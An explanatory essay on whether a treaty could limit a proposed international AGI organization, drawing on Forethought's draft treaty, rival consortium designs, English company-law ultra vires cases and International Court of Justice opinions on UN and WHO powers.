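# Can a founding treaty limit a joint AGI body? Purpose limits, the ultra vires doctrine and sunset clauses

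## What a joint AGI body would be and what limits its charter could set

An international organization is a body that several states create by treaty and give its own organs, budget and powers. Examples include the United Nations and CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The founding treaty, or charter, sets out the organization's purpose, its organs, their voting rules and their powers. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed that states also use a treaty to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all economically useful tasks that people do. A joint AGI body would be an international organization that develops or controls the most capable AI for several states at once. Some of its designers want the charter to limit it, for instance by restricting it to certain aims or setting an end date for its mandate. No such body exists, so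 there is no direct evidence on whether these limits would hold, but there is a long record of members trying to limit other international organizations in the same way.

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have proposed a joint AGI body either. The nearest real project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to the French presidency's statement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the initiative pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reported that the laboratory will be non-profit and that private partners have pledged 800 million euros over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team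 up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reported that initial funding exceeds one billion euros and that work will start in the second quarter of 2027. EFAI's founders present it as a public-private venture, not as a treaty organization, and it will begin as one developer among many.

Other official plans from the autumn of 2026 concern access or oversight. The United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative to use "Super Intelligence" for scientific discovery and to widen researchers' access to computing (IANS, 2026, *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push*). Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Britain plans to use its G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026,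 *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

The designs for a joint body therefore come from outside government. The most concrete is a draft treaty by the philosopher William MacAskill, published in January 2026 as an appendix to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. Forethought is a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI.

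### Why the designers want limits

The case for limits starts with the risk that the body becomes a de facto world government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how this could happen to the first project to build AGI without anyone having planned it. Suppose that developers know how to align an AI, that is, make it pursue the aims they choose. Somebody must then write those aims down in a "model specification" or constitution, settle the cases it leaves unclear, and revise it later. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board. That board would have final authority over how its AGI systems behave, and over how the systems they go on to build behave.

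The next step is an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research, each advance speeds up the next, and superintelligence follows quickly. If the explosion is large enough, and other actors do not check it in time, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world if it chose. Forethought gives examples, which it labels speculative. The project might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, disarm every other military power without bloodshed, or stop rivals from building superintelligence of their own. Whether to give power back would be the project's own decision. It might do so by publishing the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so that anyone with enough computing power could run it.

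Forethought argues that the outcome depends on how fast progress is during the explosion, how long it lasts, and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers. It acknowledges that nobody knows any of the three. If bottlenecks slow progress or competitors soon catch up, the project becomes a powerful supplier and existing governments continue to govern. The argument is therefore a reason to take the scenario seriously, but it falls well short of a forecast.

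On this argument, a private company is the least likely to become a world government, since its own government has far more force and can step in. No government stands above a single state's project, but other countries could threaten war, or withhold essential chipmaking components, until they got a copy of the weights. A consortium is less vulnerable to such threats because it has more hard power, may contain the whole semiconductor supply chain, and leaves fewer potential adversaries outside. A joint body is therefore the hardest kind of project for outsiders to restrain. Forethought still prefers it because the members can restrain one another if one government turns authoritarian. Restraint would then depend much more on the organization's internal rules, which the charter would set, and less on the balance of power between states.

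Two of Forethought's recommendations are charter limits. The first is that the project should run under an explicitly interim arrangement with a time limit, because people will design a better permanent one once they have had more time to think and AGI to help them. The second is that countries outside the project should get credible assurances about their sovereignty, because a state that expects to be ruled by the project may steal its model weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb its data centres. Forethought holds these views weakly, and claims only that the world government scenario makes both limits more desirable.

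### Four kinds of limit

A charter can restrain an organization in at least four ways. The sample clauses below are inventions, for illustration only.

- A restricted mandate confines the body to stated aims: "The Organization shall develop AI systems solely for medicine, basic science and research on AI safety."
- A list of banned uses forbids particular activities: "The Organization shall not train, adapt or supply any AI system for use in weapons."
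- An end date closes the body or its mandate: "This Agreement shall terminate on 31 December 2040."
- A renewal vote makes the mandate depend on repeated consent: "The mandate shall lapse every five years unless two-thirds of the members vote to extend it."

Restricted mandates and banned uses are both purpose limits, but they differ in how they treat uses the drafters did not foresee. A restricted mandate forbids such a use unless it fits a stated aim, while a list of bans allows it unless it fits one of the bans. Bans are usually easier to police, though, because it is easier to agree that a missile guidance system is a weapon than to agree on whether a project counts as basic science.

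End dates and renewal votes are forms of sunset clause. The important part of such a clause is its default rule, which sets what happens if the members decide nothing. In a body with nine members, the renewal clause above requires six votes to extend the mandate, so four opponents can end it. With the same threshold but the opposite default, the mandate would continue unless two-thirds voted to end it, and four supporters could keep the body alive against the wishes of the other five.

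### Ultra vires in company law

Lawyers call an act that breaks a purpose limit *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers". The doctrine was strictest in English company law, and its later history there is a warning to anyone drafting a restricted mandate.

The leading case is *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company v Riche*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 1875. The Companies Act 1862 required each company to register a memorandum stating its objects. Ashbury's objects were to make, sell and hire out railway carriages and other rolling stock, and to carry on business as "mechanical engineers and general contractors". Its directors bought a concession for a railway in Belgium and engaged Riche to build the line. The company later backed out and he sued. His strongest argument relied on the words "general contractors", which could be read loosely to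 cover almost any contract. The Lords read them alongside "mechanical engineers" and held that they covered only the sort of contracts mechanical engineers make, which did not include building a whole railway. The agreement was void from the start. Even a unanimous shareholder vote could not have made it valid, because the company had never had the capacity to make it. The rule protected investors, who could know what the company would do with their money, and creditors, who could know what business they were lending to.

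The ultra vires limit on companies did not last, partly because drafters learned to write around it. Companies began to register objects clauses that listed dozens of businesses, and in *Cotman v Brougham* (1918) the House of Lords accepted, with open distaste, a clause that made every item on the list an independent object. In *Bell Houses v City Wall Properties* (1966) the Court of Appeal went further and upheld a clause that let a company carry on any other business its directors thought advantageous, so the limits of the directors' powers depended on their own opinion.

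Where the doctrine still applied, it tended to hurt innocent outsiders. In *Re Jon Beauforte* (1953), a company whose registered object was making dresses had switched to making veneered panels and then failed. A supplier of fuel for the panel factory could not recover his debt, because the law presumed that he had read the registered objects and knew they did not cover panels. From 1972 Parliament protected outsiders who dealt with a company in good faith. Under the Companies Act 2006, a company's objects are unlimited unless its articles restrict them, and nobody can challenge the validity of its acts on the ground that it lacked capacity under its constitution. Directors still owe the company a duty to observe any restriction. Most American states have made much the same change.

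The ultra vires doctrine still applies to international organizations, at least in theory. A state has general powers, but an organization has only the powers its members gave it for particular ends, which international lawyers call the principle of speciality. An act outside those ends is ultra vires. The doctrine has the same two weaknesses here that undid it in company law. Members can word a purpose so broadly that it rules out very little, and declaring an act void does the most harm to those who relied on it.

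### Charters and how states amend them

A charter is both a treaty between states and the constitution of a new legal person, and these roles conflict when someone wants to change it. Under the general law of treaties, as recorded in the Vienna Convention of 1969, an amendment binds only the states that accept it. An organization could hardly run with some members under the old charter and some under the new, so most charters contain their own amendment rule, which often allows a large majority to bind the rest.

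The thresholds for amending a founding treaty differ widely. Two-thirds of UN members must vote for an amendment to the UN Charter, and two-thirds must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. States have amended the Charter only a few times, to enlarge the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council and to adjust voting rules to match. Its statement of purposes has not changed since 1945. Every member state must ratify a change to the treaties of the European Union. The International Monetary Fund requires the approval of three-fifths of its members holding 85 per cent of the votes, which lets the United States block any amendment alone.

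In all three, the organization's own bodies approve a text, and then the states accept it separately, often after a vote in parliament. At least on paper, the durability of a purpose limit depends on how demanding this procedure is. When it is very demanding, members who want a change have a reason to reinterpret the text instead of amending it.

### The Forethought draft, clause by clause

MacAskill calls his organization "Intelsat for AGI", after the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries and large companies could buy in, but the companies would not get votes. Votes would be allocated by equity, and the United States would hold just over half. Forethought presents the note as work in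 progress, and MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong and invites criticism. The text is in plain English and lacks the legal precision of a treaty, so a gap may just as easily be an oversight as a choice. It is still the fullest attempt so far to write down limits on a joint AGI body.

The summary of the proposal and the preamble of the draft treaty state the organization's aim differently. In the summary, the organization is to develop advanced AI for everyone's benefit and also to prevent "destructive or destabilising applications". In the preamble, its purpose is to build "safe, secure and beneficial AGI". The operative text no longer includes the duty to prevent destructive applications, except to whatever extent the definitions of "safe", "secure" and "beneficial" cover it.

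"Safe" means that developers have tested the models extensively to minimize the risk of losing control of them, and that the models cannot help rogue actors with catastrophic plans such as making new bioweapons. "Secure" means that not even a state-level cyberattack could steal the models, and that nobody could realistically turn them into unsafe ones. "Beneficial" covers AGI that helps people and groups reason, make decisions and cooperate better, helps protect individual rights, and helps people live longer and happier lives.

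This is a loose restriction on the body's mandate. The part of "safe" about misuse refers to rogue actors, a phrase that does not naturally describe the member governments. No definition mentions weapons, surveillance or military planning by the members. A majority could defend a missile shield as protecting individual rights, and an intelligence system as improving the decisions of groups. The test from *Ashbury* is whether an act plainly falls outside the words, and it is hard to name anything nine allied governments might want that does. The definitions do exclude losing control of a model, or building one that a terrorist could use for a bioweapon, but those limits concern accidents and outsiders.

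The nearest thing to a ban on uses is the promise not to use AI, or capabilities that result from it, to violate any country's national sovereignty or persecute people on its soil. The promise is listed among the benefits for non-member countries "in good standing", along with a share of the profits and paid access to models. Members receive the same benefits. To be in good standing, a country must verifiably not have tried to train large models without the organization's permission, and must not have launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. The organization decides which countries qualify, by two-thirds of the votes, and those that don't qualify lose the benefits. The non-members with the most to fear from the body could therefore lose this protection by a vote of the member governments. The draft also doesn't specify whether the organization or each member makes the commitment.

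Under the draft treaty, constraints on the AI's model specification are a "major decision", which requires two-thirds of the votes. For example, they should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. Such constraints would be an unusual kind of limit because they would work through the AI as well as the institution. The AI would be trained to refuse even if the board wanted to misuse it. But the treaty does not impose these constraints itself. It leaves the board to adopt them, and the board could later relax them by another two-thirds vote.

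The strictest prohibition in the text binds the members, not the organization. Members may train models above 10^27 floating-point operations (a measure of the computation used in training) only with the organization's approval and under oversight that verifies the model cannot meaningfully automate AI research. The organization may raise or lower that threshold as it sees fit, so it controls the extent of its own monopoly. Nothing stops the organization from automating AI research itself, and under the proposal, it is expected to build superintelligence eventually.

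Finally, the draft treaty sets up an interim arrangement, which "definitive arrangements" must follow no more than five years after the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. If AGI arrived in 2032, the deadline would be 2037; if it arrived after 2040, the deadline would be 2045. An expert committee decides, "if necessary", when a system counts as AGI. The draft's threshold is high, since the AI must not only be able to do the work but also do it more cheaply than human experts at every level. If the committee hesitated, the five years would start later, but the 2045 deadline would still apply.

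The draft sets no consequence for missing the date. It does not dissolve the organization, reduce its powers, give anyone custody of the models or provide for a renewal vote. Under the general law of treaties, the organization would probably continue, because a treaty normally ends only as its own terms provide or when all its parties agree. A member that wanted the body closed could argue that an interim mandate expires with its term, but one that was content could answer that the text obliges everyone to make new arrangements without cancelling the old ones. The interim rules would continue to operate during the dispute, so the members they favour would have little reason to hurry. The idea comes from Intelsat, which began under interim agreements with a deadline for permanent ones.

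All of these limits also depend on the treaty's short amendment clause. Amendments count as major decisions, like when to deploy a model or which laboratory to hire, and pass with two-thirds of the votes. The draft does not require governments or parliaments to ratify them afterwards. The proposal's summary is stricter than the treaty text because it also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions. Under either version, a large enough coalition could delete the sovereignty promise or the 2045 date under the same voting rule it uses to approve deploying a model. The UN Charter is much harder to amend, even though this body might hold much more power than the UN.

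Part of the explanation is political. The central idea of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is to give countries other than the United States real influence over only a small number of decisions and leave daily management to Washington, since the United States might never agree to a more constraining treaty. MacAskill is also wary of locking in major decisions early. Securing American consent and avoiding early lock-in are sensible aims, but both are reasons against limits that are hard to remove.

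### Rival designs

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would have a tighter mandate but no end date or renewal vote. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single, highly secure facility that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, while its members banned large training runs everywhere else. It would first build models that match existing capabilities and are provably safe, and only then expand slowly. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence. This is a real purpose limit, and it could leave the whole organization idle for years. The proposal expressly leaves aside the specific rules needed to enforce the ban on outside training. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that adopts the plan, describes an "exclusive mandate" for critical frontier research, but "exclusive"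 restricts everyone except the consortium.

A "CERN for AI" would primarily be a European research institution. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes that its mission be to pioneer trustworthy general-purpose AI. Inside the organization, a board of member representatives would protect that mission, and two independent expert boards, one of them for "Mission Alignment", would publicly check the work against it. The expert boards would advise, while the member countries would keep ultimate control. Petropoulos and colleagues favour the legal form of a Joint Undertaking, a type of partnership body under EU law. This could in effect introduce a sunset clause, because the EU commonly founds such bodies for a fixed period. For example, the 2021 regulation for EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing undertaking, gave it a term lasting until the end of 2033.

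The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that a purpose-built international body is the right vehicle for developing AGI. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) instead proposes that one or more ordinary companies develop it, with shares open to investors and governments worldwide. He intends the model for the intermediate stage before full superintelligence, but sets no date for the end of that stage. Such a company might write a public mission into its charter, but the main limits on it would come from a host government that could block a product or halt development until the company met safety standards. Bostrom argues that governance structures will come under great strain as AGI approaches, and that long-established property law may withstand that strain better than a newly devised scheme, a concern that applies to every charter discussed above. The company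 would depend on its host government, however, and much of the paper is about ways to stop that government from seizing it. International organizations usually have immunity from the courts of the country where they sit, so a joint AGI body would be safer from its host but would have no national regulator to enforce the limits in its charter.

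## The United Nations, 1949 to 1962: how implied powers grew

The United Nations is immune from national courts, so the International Court of Justice comes closest to being a judge of its powers. The Court's advisory opinions to UN bodies on legal questions are not binding, but governments and lawyers treat them as highly authoritative. In three of these opinions, between 1949 and 1962, the Court allowed the UN to do things that its Charter does not mention. The three opinions are the main source of the doctrine of implied powers, under which an organization also has unstated powers that follow from its functions or purposes. The doctrine softens the principle of speciality, because the powers that members "gave" an organization then include some they never wrote down.

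### Reparation for Injuries, 1949

In September 1948, gunmen from the Zionist militant group Lehi killed Count Folke Bernadotte in Jerusalem. Bernadotte, a Swedish diplomat, was the UN's mediator between Israel and the Arab states, and the UN wanted compensation. Governments had long brought international claims over injuries to their citizens, but the Charter did not expressly allow the UN to do the same for its staff. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim against a state for the damage to the UN itself, and whether it could also claim for the damage to the victim or his family.

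All fifteen judges answered yes to the first question, and eleven answered yes to the second. Under the rule they applied, from the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the UN has those unstated powers that it receives "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". The majority reasoned that the UN had to send people into dangerous places, and that they would work well only if they could count on its protection. An agent who depended on his own government might lose his independence from it, and a stateless agent would have no government to turn to. The judges also held that the UN could claim against non-members, which mattered because Israel did not join until the following month. Israel paid compensation in 1950.

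The American judge Green Hackworth accepted the UN's claim for its own losses but not its claim on behalf of its employees. Hackworth (1949), in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth*, described the UN as an organization of "delegated and enumerated powers". An implied power had to flow from a power that the Charter expressly granted, and had to be necessary for using it. The UN's own claim passed this test, because a body that can own property, make contracts and go to court must be able to seek compensation for its own losses. He found no express power that implied a right to claim for employees, and no need for such a right, because their own governments could still act for them and the UN could recover whatever it had reasonably paid a victim's family as part of its own damage. He thought that if members wanted the UN to do more, they could agree to it by treaty.

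Little money depended on this disagreement. The important difference was that Hackworth derived implied powers from the organization's stated powers, while the majority derived them from its duties, which are wider and vaguer and can therefore support many more powers.

### Effect of Awards, 1954

The next case began when the Secretary-General, the UN's chief official, dismissed eleven American employees who had refused to tell a US Senate committee whether they were Communists. They appealed to the UN Administrative Tribunal, which the Assembly had created in 1949 to decide staff disputes, and won a total of $179,420. The United States, which then paid a third of the regular budget, opposed payment. The casebook *Judicial Decisions on the Law of International Organizations* records the debate that followed. Australia's delegate asked by what authority the Assembly could have given up a budget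 power that the Charter had given it. New Zealand's delegate replied that the Assembly was free to change the tribunal's powers for the future, but that interfering with awards already made would, in all but the most exceptional cases, be a denial of justice.

The Assembly asked whether it had the right "on any grounds" to refuse to give effect to such an award. The judges answered, by nine votes to three, that it did not.

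The Charter does not mention a staff tribunal, so in *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), the International Court of Justice first had to decide whether the UN could create one. The Court quoted its 1949 rule and found the power essential. Disputes with staff were inevitable, no UN organ had authority to judge them, and the UN's immunity prevented employees from suing it in national courts. Without a tribunal, staff would have no judicial remedy, which would fit badly with the Charter's aim of promoting justice and make it harder to run an efficient staff.

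Some governments accepted all this but denied that the tribunal could bind the Assembly itself. They argued that an implied power covers only what is "absolutely essential", and that a tribunal without final authority would have been enough. The Court agreed that the Assembly could have created a weaker tribunal, but held that the Assembly alone could decide the "precise nature and scope" of the measure. Only the general power to set up a tribunal had to be essential, not the particular way the Assembly used it. This already loosened the test considerably, because disputes about an organization's powers are usually about a particular measure.

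In *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth* (1954), Hackworth again looked for an express power and this time found one in Article 22, which lets the Assembly create subsidiary organs. He reasoned that the tribunal was a subsidiary organ and so could not bind the Assembly. He wrote that implied powers must not "supplant or vary" the Charter's express powers. The majority replied that the tribunal was not doing the Assembly's work, since the Charter gave the Assembly no judicial function, and that national parliaments regularly create courts whose judgments bind them. The Assembly could still abolish the tribunal or provide for review of its future decisions. The Assembly paid the awards and added a review procedure in 1955.

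The implied power in this case restrained the organization by protecting eleven people against the Assembly and the UN's largest contributor. The doctrine can therefore limit organizations as well as help them escape their limits. But the court also held that the Assembly could not use its control of the budget to reject debts the UN had already incurred, and in 1962 it applied that reasoning to military operations.

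### Certain Expenses, 1962

In 1956 Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, which had nationalized the Suez Canal. Britain and France vetoed action in the Security Council, the UN body with authority to order force, so the General Assembly took over. With Egypt's consent, it created the United Nations Emergency Force (UNEF) to supervise the ceasefire. In July 1960 the Council sent a force to the Congo at the request of the new Congolese government, after Belgium had intervened in its former colony. The Secretary-General chose which countries would supply the troops. When the Council deadlocked that September, the Assembly supported the operation.

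The Assembly appropriated $100 million for the Congo operation for the first ten months of 1961, more than the UN's whole regular budget for that year. The Soviet Union refused to pay for either force, and France refused to pay for the one in the Congo. Many other members were behind on their payments. *Dissenting Opinion of President Winiarski* (Winiarski, 1962) cited UN accounts showing that only 35 members had paid their shares of the 1960 Congo costs by the end of 1961.

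Under Article 17 of the Charter, members must bear "the expenses of the Organization" in the shares that the Assembly sets. The Assembly asked the Court whether the money for the two forces counted as expenses under that article. France proposed amending the request so that the Court would first decide whether the Assembly had authorized the spending in line with the Charter, but the Assembly rejected the amendment. The judges held that they could consider that question anyway, and by nine votes to five they found that the costs were expenses of the UN.

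The objecting states had a serious argument from the text of the Charter, which gives the main role in keeping the peace to the Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. The Assembly can discuss and recommend, but Article 11 requires it to refer any question that calls for "action" to the Council. Article 43 provides for agreements between the Council and member states on the supply of troops, and the objectors argued that these agreements were the only proper way to settle who would pay. On this view, the Assembly could not make members pay for measures it had only recommended.

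The International Court of Justice's *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962) based its answer on the Charter's text. Article 24 gives the Council "primary" responsibility for peace, not exclusive responsibility. Article 14 allows the Assembly to recommend "measures", which implies some kind of action, so the "action" that Article 11 reserves to the Council must mean coercive enforcement against a state. UNEF was not enforcement because it entered Egypt with the Egyptian government's consent, and the troops in the Congo were not authorized to take military action against any state. Article 43 did not apply to forces of this kind. Even if it had, the judges would not accept that the Charter left the Council "impotent" in an emergency when there were no Article 43 agreements, and no state had ever concluded one.

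The Court then set out a more general test, under which spending counts as a UN expense only if it serves one of the UN's purposes. These include international peace, friendly relations between nations, cooperation on economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems, and respect for human rights. The judges acknowledged that the purposes were broad, though not unlimited. They added that UN action is presumed not to be ultra vires if it can fairly be called "appropriate for the fulfilment of one of the stated purposes".

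The judges had already rejected on the facts the remaining objection, that the wrong organ might have acted, but they said it would not necessarily help the objectors even if it were true. An act within the UN's functions but outside those of the organ that took it would be an irregularity in the UN's "internal structure", and the resulting cost could still be an expense of the organization. They compared this with the rule that an agent's unauthorized act can bind a company towards outsiders. In *Ashbury*, by contrast, the company was not bound, and the railway contractor bore the loss. The newer rule protects outsiders better, but members who objected to the act must share its cost.

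The judges also noted that the Charter has no procedure for testing whether the acts of UN organs are valid, so each organ must judge its own powers, at least at first. They then relied heavily on what the organs had done. The Assembly had provided for unforeseen peace and security costs in its budget resolutions every year since 1947, usually without a dissenting vote. It had treated UNEF's costs as UN expenses year after year. Both the Council and the Assembly had repeatedly approved the Secretary-General's conduct in the Congo. This is an argument from subsequent practice, which uses what members and organs do after a treaty comes into force as evidence of what the treaty means.

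### Objections from inside the Court

Judge Fitzmaurice, who voted with the majority, made some of the best criticisms of the argument from practice. Fitzmaurice (1962), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice*, warned that the argument could become circular, because the Assembly had asked whether some of that practice was legal. Payment also does not prove that a state accepts a duty to pay. Members often contribute voluntarily, and some had paid under protest because they did not want to withhold money.

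Fitzmaurice also thought the point about the wrong organ "must not be pressed too far". The point made sense for protecting outsiders, such as a supplier who had sold the UN trucks. But the 1962 dispute was between the UN and its own members, and when drafters give a task exclusively to one organ, they do so because of who sits on it and how it votes. This seems right, and it matters a great deal for charter design, because a veto protects its holder much less if another organ can approve the operation the holder blocked and then charge the holder for it.

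Fitzmaurice worried most about money. Some governments had argued that once the Assembly had divided a cost among the members, nobody could question whether the cost was valid. If so, the Assembly could "do almost anything" merely by deciding to spend. Fitzmaurice did not read the majority as going that far. He thought the presumption of validity was strong but rebuttable, and would not arise at all where the spending was manifestly invalid. He admitted, however, that no court could give a binding ruling on whether someone had rebutted it.

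The dissenters objected for different reasons. Bustamante (1962), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Bustamante*, gave only a conditional answer because he thought the Court first had to examine whether the underlying resolutions conformed to the Charter. The Soviet judge, Koretsky, considered the operations ultra vires and warned against letting the ends justify the means, according to Bishop's digest of the opinions. Winiarski, the Court's Polish president, made the argument most relevant to purpose limits. He argued that the Charter states its purposes so broadly that pursuing one of them cannot be enough to make an organ's action lawful. The drafters had carefully divided powers among the organs, and he believed they would rather have given up some useful action than upset that balance.

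### From "essential" to "appropriate"

In 1949 an unstated power had to be essential to the UN's duties. In 1954 the general power still had to be essential, but the Assembly could choose how to use it. By 1962 an action only had to be appropriate to a stated purpose, and the burden had moved to whoever said it was not. This summary makes the change sound a little neater than it was. The first two opinions concerned whether a power existed, while the third concerned whether members had to pay for something the UN had already done, and a careful lawyer could apply both standards. The 1949 majority had also used "essential" generously, as Hackworth complained. Still, the stricter standard matters less if an organization can send troops and bill its members under the looser one.

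The wording of an organization's purpose matters more when the test for implied powers is looser. Suppose a charter states that an organization "shall act for the benefit of all humanity", and its board votes to build a fleet of surveillance satellites. Under Hackworth's test, the plan would fail unless the fleet was necessary to exercise a power stated in the charter. Under the 1949 rule, the board would have to show that the satellites were essential to the organization's duties. That is a real obstacle, although a duty this vague gives a court little to judge the claim against. Under the 1962 rule, the board would need only a fair case that satellites are appropriate for benefiting humanity, perhaps because they could give warning of famines or troop movements. Showing that some people would be worse off would not rebut that case, since most policies that benefit humanity as a whole leave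 someone worse off. The clause might still exclude a project that openly served one member and harmed everyone else, but it is hard to think of much else it would exclude.

Suppose the charter says that the organization "shall operate seismic stations to give warning of earthquakes". The 1962 rule could allow armed guards for a station in a war zone, but probably not satellites that photograph armies. The presumption gives an organization a wide choice of means, but a narrowly worded purpose still rules out many activities.

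One specific limit in the UN Charter did survive 1962. The judges agreed that only the Security Council could order coercion against a state, and they took care to show that neither force had engaged in it. Even so, whether the limit applied depended on how one described the facts. UN troops in the Congo fought the forces of Katanga, a province that had declared independence, and this fell outside the limit only because Katanga was not a state.

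### The case for implied powers

The word "peacekeeping" does not appear in the Charter. Its drafters expected the great powers to supply troops to the Council under Article 43 and to act together against aggressors, but the Cold War made that impossible. UNEF was an improvised replacement, lightly armed and dependent on the host's consent. The frontier between Egypt and Israel stayed largely quiet for the ten years UNEF was there, and war broke out within weeks after Egypt demanded in May 1967 that it leave. UNEF may not deserve all the credit for the quiet, but few governments today would want a UN without the power to send such a force. UN peacekeepers received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1988.

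On a strict reading of the Charter, members would have had to amend it first, and any permanent member of the Security Council could have blocked the amendment. Because drafters cannot foresee everything, a charter that is strictly read and nearly impossible to amend may leave its organization useless when members need it. The opinions also met practical needs. The 1949 opinion gave UN staff some protection in the field, and the 1954 opinion gave them a remedy against their employer.

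These are good reasons to want some implied powers, but weaker reasons for the 1962 presumption, because the Court's reading of "primary" and "action" was already enough to justify UNEF and the Congo force. The presumption also protected future acts that nobody had yet examined. Dissatisfied members had a fair complaint too, since the permanent members had joined an organization where they could veto the use of force, and the flexibility that made peacekeeping possible weakened that veto.

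### The refusal to pay

The Assembly accepted the opinion in December 1962, but the Soviet Union and France still did not pay. In the United Nations budget committee, one delegate argued that the opinion lacked the authority its sponsors had hoped for, because five judges had dissented and four of the nine in the majority had recorded reservations.

Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member loses its vote in the Assembly once its arrears equal or exceed the contributions due from it for the previous two full years, unless the Assembly finds that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. The Soviet Union had passed this threshold by late 1964, and France passed it in January 1965. *The Changing United Nations Constitutionalism* describes a Western-sponsored move to take away both countries' votes. The Soviet Union threatened to leave the UN if that happened. To avoid a confrontation,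 the Assembly held almost its entire 1964-65 session without voting and adopted only measures that no member opposed. In August 1965 the United States gave up its demand that the Assembly apply Article 19, so two of the UN's most powerful members kept their votes despite defying the Court's opinion. The United States added that it reserved the same freedom to refuse payment in future.

Withholding money did limit the UN, though not in the way the objectors had first intended. The Congo operation ended Katanga's secession and continued until June 1964. Other members, above all the United States, covered much of the gap through voluntary contributions and by buying UN bonds. Withholding had a greater effect on later operations. The UN force sent to Cyprus in 1964 depended on voluntary contributions, and the Security Council has authorized every new peacekeeping force since the crisis. The Soviet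 Union and France had lost the legal argument about which organ could create a force but largely got their way in practice. They did not narrow the UN's purposes, and peacekeeping later grew far beyond what it had been in 1962.

Withholding contributions has defects as a substitute for legal limits. Fitzmaurice had accepted that members might keep a right to refuse payment as a last resort, but he warned that a free right to withhold would give the largest contributors a veto that the Charter never granted them. A small state that stops paying barely affects the budget, and it has little protection against losing its vote. Refusing to pay is also as effective against lawful spending as against unlawful spending. It works only while an organization depends on its members' contributions, so a body with enough income of its own could ignore it.

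## The World Health Organization's nuclear weapons question, 1996: a limit that held

On 8 July 1996 the International Court of Justice refused a request for an advisory opinion from the World Health Organization (WHO) because the question lay outside WHO's functions. In *Certain Expenses* (1962), the Court had presumed that the UN was acting within its powers. It read WHO's constitution much more strictly, even though a majority of the member states that voted had decided that WHO had the power to ask the question.

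### How the World Health Assembly came to ask

The request grew out of a campaign that Dewes and Green describe in *The World Court Project*. From 1986, a network of peace activists, doctors and lawyers worked to bring nuclear weapons before the Court. Treaties outlawed chemical and biological weapons, but none specifically prohibited nuclear ones. The UN General Assembly may ask the Court any legal question, but early attempts to persuade it to ask about nuclear weapons failed. The campaign also tried the World Health Assembly, where all WHO members vote.

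Oda (1996), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Oda*, traced what happened next through the Assembly's records. In May 1992 fourteen states proposed that WHO prepare a request. WHO's Legal Counsel replied that the legality of nuclear weapons did "not so readily fit" the 22 functions in WHO's constitution, and the agenda committee left the item off. In January 1993 the Legal Counsel repeated his advice to the Executive Board, adding that the UN's own legal office agreed that the UN was better placed to handle the matter. The Board put the item forward anyway.

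At the Assembly that May, the United States moved that the draft resolution was outside WHO's competence and lost a secret ballot by 62 votes to 38. Australia, New Zealand and Sweden said they had abstained in committee because they thought WHO lacked the power to make the request. The full Assembly adopted the resolution by 73 votes to 40, with 10 abstentions and 41 of the 164 members absent. The question in the resolution was whether, given the health and environmental effects, a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations "under international law including the WHO Constitution".

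The members had therefore debated the limit openly, and their own lawyer had told them they were about to cross it. If the limit had depended only on legal advice and a majority vote, it would have failed at this point.

The campaign then succeeded in New York as well. Peace and Health Blog's *30 Years Later* (2026) reports that in December 1994 the General Assembly voted 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask whether international law permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". The Court heard the two requests together.

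### Why the Court refused

WHO is a specialized agency, which means it has its own treaty and members and is linked to the UN by an agreement. Under Article 96 of the UN Charter, a specialized agency's request for an advisory opinion must meet three conditions. The General Assembly must have authorized the agency to ask for opinions, the question must be a legal one, and it must arise "within the scope of [the agency's] activities". The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) explains that WHO plainly had authorization, and that a question about states' legal obligations is a legal question whatever the political motives behind it. The request failed on the third condition.

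The judges began with the 22 functions in Article 2 of WHO's constitution. They accepted that these allow WHO to study the health effects of nuclear weapons and to take measures to protect people if someone used them. But none of the functions mentions the legality of a dangerous activity, and none depends on it, because victims would need the same medical care whether or not the weapon was used lawfully.

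The Assembly had relied on four functions, including the power to propose conventions on health and a general power to take "all necessary action" towards WHO's objective. The Court found that none was sufficiently connected to the question. The Assembly had also argued that "primary prevention" was the only useful response to nuclear war, because no health service could cope with one, and that prevention required clarity about the law. The judges replied that WHO could take only those preventive measures that fell within its functions. They noted that the WHO report behind this argument had disclaimed any role in outlining the political steps that would remove the threat.

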